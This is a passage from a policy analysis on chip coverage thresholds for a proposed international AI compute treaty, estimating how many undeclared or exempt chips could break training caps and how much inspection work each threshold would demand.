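The same few numbers recur because only the combined TPP of the undeclared chips matters. With these settings, chips totaling 1.7 million TPP, equal to about 107 H100s, can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The threshold is that total divided by the number of undeclared chips.

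### Choosing the inputs

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% utilisation for a frontier data centre, while MIRI assumes 50%. A violator with badly matched chips and slow links would probably achieve lower utilisation than either figure.

A one-year limit on the run can be defended because, while algorithms are improving, a developer can sometimes finish sooner by waiting for a better method before starting. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the developer finishes sooner by waiting whenever the run would take longer than 1 ÷ ln(g) years. At a threefold annual improvement, that is about 11 months. But a treaty that stopped AI research would remove this reason to wait, and a patient government might then accept a run of several years.

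The number of undeclared chips is the hardest input to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hides its hardware. That estimate is for AI accelerators, which a treaty would normally cover, so hiding them would break the rules. Owning undeclared chips below the threshold is legal, so a violator could buy many more of them before anyone had grounds to object.

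Hidden covered chips also limit what a low threshold can achieve. Under the assumptions above, ten thousand H100s would complete about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A state that can hide that many can break a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP wherever the threshold is. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the treaty controls the best chips well enough that a cheater would turn to weaker ones.

### Why strict caps reach consumer hardware

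A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP with 10,000 undeclared chips gives a TPP threshold of 1,700. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which implies a TPP of roughly 1,600 to 5,300 for that hardware. The treaty would therefore cover most gaming PCs.

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold falls to 170. A chip reaches that level if it can perform 21 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and manufacturers advertise higher speeds for the AI circuits in recent laptops and some phones. No government could register all of these devices, and inspectors would learn almost nothing from such a register.

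The formula is too pessimistic for laptop chips, because nobody would get 30% utilisation from 10,000 of them. At 5%, the threshold would rise from 170 to about 1,000. But a violator could obtain weak chips in much larger numbers, and with 100,000 of them at 5% utilisation, the threshold would fall to about 100. The formula treats the number of chips and their utilisation as fixed, but both depend on which chips the threshold leaves uncovered.

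A chip threshold alone cannot enforce a cap as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters would have to choose a higher threshold that exempts ordinary computers, and rely on the cluster threshold to stop anyone from gathering too many uncovered chips.

### What a threshold of 4,800 would protect

The same equation can run backwards from an existing threshold. A chip just under a TPP of 4,800, the main US level, performs 300 trillion FP16 operations per second. Ten thousand of them at 30% utilisation for a year give:

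10,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly three times a cap of 10²⁵ and 28 times MIRI's cap, which the cluster would pass in about 13 days. A violator would need about 35,000 such chips to reach 10²⁶ in a year.

Under the US rules, the chips in this example would have to be gaming products, because the density tests limit uncovered data-centre chips to just under 2,400. Ten thousand of these data-centre chips would complete 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The US levels would therefore not suit the stricter caps, but they would suit a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP if the treaty's drafters were confident that nobody could collect tens of thousands of uncovered chips.

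### Where the 16 H100s come from

Scher and colleagues used this kind of calculation to choose 16 H100s as the largest group of chips that their draft leaves unmonitored. Besides the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft has two lower limits. Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and a limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The table shows how long 16 H100-equivalents would take to reach each limit:

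| Number format and utilisation | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 at 50% (MIRI's assumption) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| FP16 at 50% | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| FP16 at 30% | 24 days | 244 days | 6.7 years |
| 4-bit at 50%, on newer chips with the same total TPP | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The differences between formats arise because the draft counts raw operations whenever they exceed the FP16 equivalent. If it counted only FP16 equivalents, the FP8 group would presumably take four years to reach the cap by that count, even though it would have performed 10²⁴ operations in two. Counting raw operations makes sense as long as training in the shorter format works nearly as well as training in FP16.

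The limit on the group, however, uses TPP, which gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. A group at that limit can therefore reach the cap sooner as chips gain faster circuits for low-precision formats. If 4-bit training proves good enough, the two-year margin will shrink to one year even if the group's TPP stays the same.

A group size of 16 H100s is reasonable for the main cap but too large for the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training existing models. On MIRI's own assumptions, an uncovered group of chips could break that limit in 73 days. For this to take two years, as it does with the main cap, the draft would have to lower the group size to fewer than two H100s.

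Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly on the basis of running times. They also wanted a number high enough to spare hobbyists, and they expected that groups of fewer than 100 chips would already be quite difficult to find. The figure is a compromise between what would be safe and what inspectors could enforce, and they say it might have to fall to eight.

### Caps in the published proposals

The four proposals with numerical limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison are the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025). A "regulated" activity requires monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues, and a licence under *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The final column adds the coverage threshold that each prohibition would imply, assuming 10,000 undeclared chips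 and the settings used above.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) | Speed regulated above (FLOP/s) | Implied TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | 170 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None | 1,700 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ | 170,000 |
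| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 170,000 |

A threshold of 170,000 is nearly five times the B200's TPP, so neither of the last two proposals would need any of the chips rated earlier to be registered just to stop someone from using 10,000 of them to break its prohibition. But both also require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold must be low enough to protect the lowest limit that the parties intend to enforce. To stop people from evading the licence on undeclared chips, the parties would need a threshold of 1,700, the same as for a prohibition at 10²⁵ FLOP.

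The speed limits in these two proposals differ by a factor of ten, although their training limits are the same. At 30% utilisation, hardware running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the licensing level in *A Narrow Path*, would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Hardware running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, would need about 13 months. The lower limit leaves a wide margin for better algorithms or for several sites working together, while the higher one leaves almost none.

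Earlier proposals varied even more. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds for oversight from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and one outright prohibition at 2.5 × 10²⁵. The lowest figure, from a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Wasil, is low enough for a home computer to exceed. A single RTX 4090 at 30% utilisation would pass 10²¹ FLOP in about four months.

### How much the inputs move the result

The baseline for the next table is a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 undeclared chips, a one-year run and 30% utilisation in FP16. Each row changes only the inputs listed in it. A lower threshold covers more hardware.

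| Change | Threshold (TPP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,700 |
| Training in FP8 | 850 |
| Training in FP8 at 50% utilisation | 510 |
| A two-year run | 850 |
| 100,000 undeclared chips | 170 |
| One year of algorithmic progress at 3× | 560 |
| One year of algorithmic progress at 6× | 280 |
| One year of algorithmic progress at 60× | 28 |
| The same chips spread over 8 sites | 2,500 |
| The same chips spread over 10,000 sites | 10,000 |
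| A post-training limit at a tenth of the cap | 170 |

As algorithms improve, the cap has to fall, and the coverage threshold falls in proportion. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

A threefold rate is at the low end of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about that rate by tracking how quickly the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen for open models, then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is indirect evidence for setting a treaty threshold, since it measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

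*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates training efficiency more directly. It combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and fits this equation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures how good its training method is. The average k is 0.168 across three families of Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

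The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, it measures how quickly the minimum compute used to reach that level fell. This is close to the rate that matters for a treaty, because a violator would often be trying to match an ability that others had already reached. But the figure of 60 is a subjectively weighted average across capability levels, so it is better to treat it as a warning than as a forecast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at several times a year, and possibly ten times or more.

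These rates might not continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the move to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped large runs more than small ones. If much of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets, a treaty that stopped that growth would also slow progress, and a small hidden run would gain less than these rates imply.

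Even the low estimate is a serious problem over a few years. At 30% utilisation, an RTX 4090 completes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, or 1/320 of MIRI's cap. If efficiency improved threefold each year, then in a little over five years a single card could do in a one-year run what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching that point would take about three years at a sixfold rate and less than 18 months at a 60-fold rate. Barnett considers compute-based governance probably infeasible once one consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

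Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would lower a threshold of 1,700 to about 235, perhaps before the treaty body could meet. They therefore propose restricting AI research as well as hardware. This would be the most contentious part of such a treaty, but without it a fixed chip threshold with a strict cap would not last long.

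**Training across separated sites** wastes some compute, which allows a higher threshold for a given number of chips. But it also lets a violator use many more chips, because they no longer have to be in one place, and this calls for a lower threshold.

In ordinary training, every site must exchange its results after each batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections. A method called DiLoCo avoids most of the traffic by letting each site process up to 500 batches alone before combining its changes with the others'. Sites can also round off the numbers they send. The developer Prime Intellect used both techniques to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The sites worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising.

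Spreading a training run over several sites produces a less capable model for the same amount of compute. Using eight sites has the same effect as cutting the run's compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends that trend to estimate a factor of about six for 10,000 sites. The same trend gives about 1.8 for 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart discuss a run over 20 data centres that costs 30% more than a centralised one, and judge that a state could easily afford it. A state willing to spend billions could probably afford 80% more too.

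When MIRI's 16-chip groups train a model together, the extra chips far outweigh the lost efficiency. On the same trend, three groups would need about ten months to match a centralised run of 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with two years for one group. A hundred groups, each too small to attract monitoring by itself, would need about 18 days.

The largest training runs over the internet have used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and their size has grown about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up with the biggest developers this decade. But a strict treaty cap is far below the frontier and much easier to reach. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, has an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is the same as that of the 10,000 chips just under a TPP of 4,800, so Templar could also complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days.

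Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that they cannot hold a large model. One version of MIRI's draft does this by covering any group with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. An uncovered group could then contain only 13 H20s, compared with 107 under the speed limit alone. A memory limit would help against training methods that keep a full copy of the model at every site. It would help less against the method used by Pluralis Research, which trained a model with 8 billion weights by dividing it among the participating machines.

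**Post-training of existing models** undermines the assumption that a violator trains a model from scratch. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so a violator can start from a model that the treaty would now forbid anyone to train.

The relevant limit is then the one on further training, which MIRI sets at a tenth of its main cap. This lowers the coverage threshold tenfold. With a limit of 10²³ FLOP, the threshold is a TPP of 17 for 10,000 undeclared chips, and still only 170 for 1,000 chips.

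Reinforcement learning allows a somewhat higher threshold, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory while a model generates text. At 5% utilisation, 1,000 chips would imply a threshold of about 1,000. But the work is easier to spread across sites, since those that generate text can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, and the nodes that generated text used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

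Barnett notes that developers can make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer, which uses compute that a training cap does not count. A frontier model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. If a model dangerous enough to need controls were already public, drafters would have to determine which chips could run it, and a threshold derived from a training cap would not help them do so.

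## Counting the chips covered and the inspections they require

The calculated thresholds range from a TPP of 17 to far above any current chip's rating, depending on the cap and the cheater. The choice of threshold also determines how much hardware inspectors must track. Four levels span the practical range: 15,000, just below the H100's rating; 4,800 and 1,600, the two main US levels; and 300, which a new laptop can exceed if its AI unit performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

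### Accelerators above each line

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many accelerators the largest designers have shipped in each quarter since 2022, and their combined speed in H100-equivalents. Dividing a chip model's combined speed by the number shipped and multiplying by 15,824, the H100's TPP, gives the model's approximate TPP. For example, Amazon's 125,000 Trainium2 chips from early 2024 count as 84,250 H100-equivalents, so each has a TPP of about 10,700.

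| Threshold (TPP) | Chips shipped by September 2024 (sum of Epoch's estimates) | Share of combined speed | Chips shipped by end of 2025 (extrapolated) | Share of combined speed (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 3.3 million | 68% | About 8 million | About 70% |
| 4,800 | 5.5 million | 86% | About 15 million | About 95% |
| 1,600 | 9.1 million | Over 99% | About 20 million | Over 99% |
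| 300 | 9.2 million | 100% | About 20 million | 100% |

The extrapolation starts from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which puts total shipments at roughly 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity. The extrapolated columns assume that nearly all of Nvidia's later chips except the H20 rate above 15,000, and that sales of the slowest models gradually declined. The extrapolated counts could easily be wrong by a million or two chips.

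Even the figures in the first column are inexact. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the highest plausible figure for a given chip is usually about twice the lowest. The data cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and do not subtract retired chips. Epoch also compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which underrates the few that run 16-bit arithmetic equally fast.

A threshold of 15,000 would cover mostly Nvidia and AMD products. It would leave out Trainium2, both Huawei chips in the data (about 5,600 and 12,200), and Google's TPU v6e (about 14,700). Lowering the threshold to 4,800 would cover all of these.

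Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 adds 3.7 million of the chips shipped by September 2024, but only 14% of the combined speed. About four-fifths of these chips are Google or Amazon designs, which the two companies mostly install in their own data centres. Nearly all the others are H20s for China. For data-centre products, the lower threshold would therefore add few new owners, and inspectors would probably be visiting many of the same buildings anyway to check the faster chips there.

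### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs and self-driving-car chips out of its Nvidia counts. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and most fall below the higher thresholds. As a rough estimate, suppose 150 million cards are in use, 2% of which rate at least 4,800 and a third at least 1,600. The next table contains only assumptions like these and figures derived from them.

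| Threshold (TPP) | Gaming cards covered | Other hardware covered | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | None | Very little | Thousands |
| 4,800 | 3 million | A few server CPUs | Millions |
| 1,600 | 50 million | Server CPUs with matrix circuits | Tens of millions |
| 300 | Most of the 150 million | Many other server CPUs and new laptops | Hundreds of millions |

If the 50 million cards had an average TPP of 2,500, their combined computing power would equal that of about 8 million H100s, or 40% of all the accelerators shipped by the end of 2025. But that power would be spread over tens of millions of homes and offices.

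CSET's review of AI chip products helps show which kinds of hardware a threshold catches, although it counts products rather than units sold. CSET mainly checked products with a TPP of at least 1,600, so its list is less reliable for much lower thresholds. It expects a growing share of CPUs to exceed the US thresholds. A CPU could exceed a threshold of 300 even without matrix circuits. For example, a CPU with 64 cores, each completing 256 8-bit operations per cycle at 2.9 billion cycles per second, has a TPP of about 380.

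### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of AI computing power to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to estimate how much hardware could be hidden. They start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

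They call these units chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The 1.12 million attributed to China is too low to be a chip count, because Nvidia and Huawei had already shipped about 1.2 million chips for the Chinese market by September 2024. It is also 5.5% of 20.2 million, which matches Epoch's estimate of the Chinese share of computing power. The mistake hardly affects the total, because the average accelerator shipped by the end of 2025 was about as fast as an H100. It matters more for the missing million, which could be 440,000 B200s or 6.7 million H20s.

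Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company and does not track locations. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Some chips are also no longer with their official owners. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

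Inspectors would also need to look outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were operating, assuming that chips take three months to enter service. The other 4 million would have been with server assemblers, in transit or awaiting installation. If the treaty registered chips only when they entered a data centre, it would miss about a fifth of the stock.

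### Finding sites that nobody declares

Inspectors can visit a declared site whatever its size, but an undeclared site has to be found first. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this is mostly possible at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner is not trying to hide the facility, and becomes much harder below that. The main clue is the cooling equipment:

| Facility | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centres worldwide above this power |
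|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every test facility above 10 MW but missed all four below that level, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

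Electricity records can help identify data centres, but many other buildings also draw power steadily. At 10 MW, these include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (US officials have identified 137). At 0.1 MW, a data centre resembles millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone. A data centre that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

The site counts come from a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whose range for sites above 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval. They warned that this range was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese data centres. The counts include data centres that do no AI work, and they predate much of the recent building boom. The middle row gives only upper and lower bounds because Pilz and Heim gave no figure for 1 MW.

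Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They did not examine deliberate concealment in much depth, or the legal and political obstacles to a search.

### A model of the inspection work

With some assumptions about visits, the site counts give an estimate of the work:

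inspector-days per year = sites × visits per year × inspector-days per visit

Each visit includes checking a sample of chips against the register. If a fraction f of a site's chips is missing or mislabelled, a random sample of n chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them when:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For f = 1%, n is about 300 whether the site has 10,000 chips or 300,000, so inspectors at large sites need to check only a small fraction of the chips. At a site with 100 chips, where 1% is a single chip, they would have to check 95 for the same assurance.

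Suppose one inspector can check 100 chips a day. A visit to a large site then takes three inspector-days for sampling, plus perhaps three more for records, cameras and seals. Smaller sites might average four inspector-days in total. The last two rows assume that each gaming card is in a different home and that inspectors visit 1% of these homes each year.

| Sites | Number visited | Visits per year | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days per year |
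|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 12 | 6 | 24,000 to 95,000 |
| Data centres from 0.1 to 10 MW | 9,700 to 28,700 | 1 | 4 | 39,000 to 115,000 |
| Homes with a gaming card rated 4,800 or more | 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Homes with a gaming card rated 1,600 or more | 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |

The two data-centre rows add up to between 63,000 and 210,000 inspector-days a year. If an inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, that requires 630 to 2,100 inspectors. The number needed for AI could be lower, since many of these data centres contain no accelerators. The 16 million operating H100-equivalents can fill at most 1,600 large AI sites of 10,000 each.

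The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. In the early 2020s, its inspectors spent about 14,000 days a year in the field, and its safeguards budget was roughly €150 million.

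There are therefore about as many data centres above 10 MW as facilities the IAEA already handles, though visiting them monthly would take about two to seven times as many field days as the IAEA spends now. Including the smaller data centres raises this to between 4.5 and 15 times. If costs grew in proportion, the budget would be between €0.7 billion and €2.2 billion a year. The chips cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so finding and training enough inspectors would probably be harder than paying for them.

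Some large sites would need more than monthly visits. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access at first, and note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Keeping two resident inspectors at every data centre above 10 MW would take 670 to 2,650 people. Better cameras and on-chip monitoring could later reduce that number.

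### What wide coverage costs

Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to projects with thousands of AI chips, partly because of gaming hardware. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match 33 H100s in computing power. To verify how people use even tens of AI chips, states would therefore have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards. Baker and colleagues also see some benefit in leaving small-scale computing alone, because this limits government overreach. They suggest that a threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical.

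The loss of privacy would be greatest where the hardware is in people's homes. A threshold of 1,600 with no exemption for gaming products would put about 50 million cards on the register, and inspectors could check them only by entering homes or running monitoring software on personal computers. Scher and colleagues, who favour a strict treaty, doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

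Trade would also suffer, because the MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for each transfer of AI chips. If stores sell 30 million graphics cards a year and a third of them rate at least 1,600, the treaty body would have to process about 27,000 sales a day. Under the draft's commentary, states would monitor only sales above one H100-equivalent, which would avoid most of this burden.

On some visits, inspectors will also find discrepancies that have innocent explanations. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the site or activity more closely. If 2% of visits to the smaller data centres led to a 20-day investigation, the investigations would take between 3,900 and 11,500 inspector-days a year, most of them probably spent on clerical errors. The upper figure is not far below the IAEA's entire field effort.

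Verification methods can also miss violations smaller than their margin of error. Baker and colleagues make this point about sensors that estimate a data centre's computing from measurements such as its power use. Epoch AI lists a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents as the world's largest in June 2025. A 1% error there would leave 3,000 H100-equivalents undetected, as many as 30 sites with 100 each, and they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. Improving measurements at the largest sites may therefore do more to enforce a strict cap than inspecting dozens more small sites.

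### How far down to inspect

Scher and colleagues set their cluster limit at 16 H100-equivalents despite these burdens. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock. If inspectors covered 95% of the 16 million operating H100-equivalents, 800,000 would remain unmonitored, far more than a cheater would need to break the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

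That is a strong argument for a low cap, but it is much weaker for a high one. The table uses the inspection model's figures and assumes training in FP8 at half utilisation:

| Site | H100-equivalents checked per inspector-day | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 56 minutes | 4 days |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,700 | 28 hours | 4 months |
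| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 250 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 25 | 4 months | 32 years |
| One RTX 4090 in a home | 0.3 | 96 years | 9,600 years |

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, routine inspections add little at sites below a cutoff somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A smaller site would take years to break the cap by itself, and inspectors could use that time to look for groups of sites working together. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, sites of 100 H100-equivalents still matter, although a day of inspection there covers less than a sixtieth as much computing power as a day at a site of 10,000. Random visits to homes are not worthwhile under either cap. Someone using gaming cards would need hundreds or thousands of them, and sales records are a better way to detect this.

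Inspecting declared sites also does little to find a cheater who has declared nothing. Satellites are unreliable for finding clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, so at that scale inspectors may learn more from following sales records or interviewing technicians than from recounting a university's chips. Scher and colleagues recommend both methods for locating smaller clusters, and would let governments require owners to report every cluster above the limit.

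Their draft also cuts inspection work by reducing the number of sites. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Suppose the 800,000 H100-equivalents outside the large sites were in clusters averaging 100. Visiting all 8,000 clusters once a year would take 32,000 inspector-days. If their owners moved them into 80 facilities of 10,000, monthly visits would take about 5,800 inspector-days a year. Scher and colleagues do not consider the move too burdensome, but a hospital or ministry that keeps its data in-house for security might disagree.

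Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with the largest sites. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared and centralised within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. With 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, there can be at most 160 sites in the first group and 1,600 in both groups combined. Intelligence agencies probably already know where most of these sites are, so the treaty body could begin work before it had hired enough people for the smaller ones.

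The drawback, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that states get more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The treaty could reduce this risk by staging only the inspections and requiring every owner to declare covered chips by the same early date. Any undeclared covered chip that inspectors later found would then be a violation, even if its site was not due for inspection until the following year.

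## Projecting how uncovered chips add up across generations

These counts describe hardware that exists today, but a chip threshold has to work for years while manufacturers keep making ordinary chips faster. If the parties leave the threshold where it is, gaming cards, and later laptops, will exceed it, and the register will fill with hardware that nobody meant to cover. If they raise it to keep ordinary hardware out, each generation of exempt chips will be more powerful than the last, and the computing power outside the treaty will grow.

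Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if authorities track every new chip into a monitored facility, they need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement begins. A single search is enough for the AI accelerators in their analysis, but not for exempt chips, because shops keep selling those legally every year.

### A model of the exempt stock

The computing power of all exempt chips in use, in H100-equivalents, is:

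exempt stock = sum of (chips shipped in a year × their average TPP) ÷ 15,824

The total includes every year's chips that are still in use. Suppose manufacturers ship 10 million exempt chips a year, the first year's chips have an average TPP of 1,000, and each year's chips are 30% faster than the last. Over five years, the average TPPs are 1,000, 1,300, 1,690, 2,197 and 2,856, which add up to 9,043. Multiplying by 10 million and dividing by 15,824, the TPP of an H100, gives about 5.7 million H100-equivalents.

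In the seventh year the typical new chip reaches a TPP of 4,827 and crosses the main US threshold of 4,800. The next table shows what happens then if each chip stays in use for five years. In the last column, the parties raise the threshold fast enough to keep these chips exempt.

| Year | TPP of a new chip | Chips on the register, threshold fixed at 4,800 | Exempt stock, threshold fixed at 4,800 (H100-equivalents) | Exempt stock, rising threshold (H100-equivalents) |
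|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | None | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| 5 | 2,856 | None | 5.7 million | 5.7 million |
| 7 | 4,827 | 10 million | 6.6 million | 9.7 million |
| 10 | 10,604 | 40 million | 2.3 million | 21 million |
| 11 | 13,786 | 50 million | None | 28 million |

The change would be less abrupt in a real market, where the fastest cards cross the threshold first (the RTX 4090 already has) and the cheapest cross it years later. Manufacturers might also keep some products just below a fixed threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. If they did this with all 10 million chips a year, the exempt stock would level off at about 15 million H100-equivalents instead of disappearing, whereas under a rising threshold it would have no upper limit.

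The model leaves out improvements in algorithms, which matter more than improvements in chips. Chips improve 4.8-fold between the first and seventh years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as in the lower estimates, it would fall 729-fold over the same period.

### Current shipments, ratings and lifetimes

Ten million chips a year is too low a figure for gaming hardware. Peddie (2026) counts 11.2 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (*Q3'26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). He gives 12.5 million for the second quarter, which implies about 11.4 million for the first (*Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). The trade site I-Connect007 reports 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. The total for the four quarters is about 46.5 million, roughly 50% more than the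 30 million assumed earlier when estimating the cost of approving sales.

The forecasts changed more between reports than the counts did. Shipments shrink by 9.1% a year to 2028 in the newer report's forecast, but by only 2.5% a year to 2030 in the previous report's.

Lifetimes have to be inferred by comparing the number of cards in use with yearly shipments. The second-quarter report forecasts 193 million cards in use by 2030, which is between four and five years of shipments. Graphics processors of all kinds, including those built into ordinary processors, seem to last longer. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* reports 76.6 million shipped in one quarter and forecasts nearly 3 billion in use by 2029, or about ten years of shipments. A government collecting old cards could presumably keep them running at least that long.

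The low estimate for performance growth is about 11% a year, based on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which launched a little over two years after the RTX 4090 with a 27% higher TPP. The high estimate is 30% a year, close to the rate at which governments have raised their export limit for ordinary computers since 2006. No source gives the average TPP of the cards sold, so the starting ratings below are assumptions.

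| Case | Shipments, starting at 46.5 million a year | Starting TPP | Yearly improvement | Years in use | Exempt stock in year 5 (H100-equivalents) | Exempt stock in year 10 (H100-equivalents) | Typical card crosses 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falling 9.1% a year | 1,000 | 11% | 4 | 12 million | 13 million | Year 17 |
| Middle | Falling 2.5% a year | 1,500 | 20% | 5 | 31 million | 68 million | Year 8 |
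| High | Constant | 2,000 | 30% | 10 | 53 million | 250 million | Year 5 |

These figures leave out cards people already own when the treaty begins, and the year-10 column assumes a rising threshold. In the low case, falling sales almost offset the gains in chip performance, so the stock barely grows. In the high case, the stock has more than ten times the computing power of all accelerators sold by the end of 2025.

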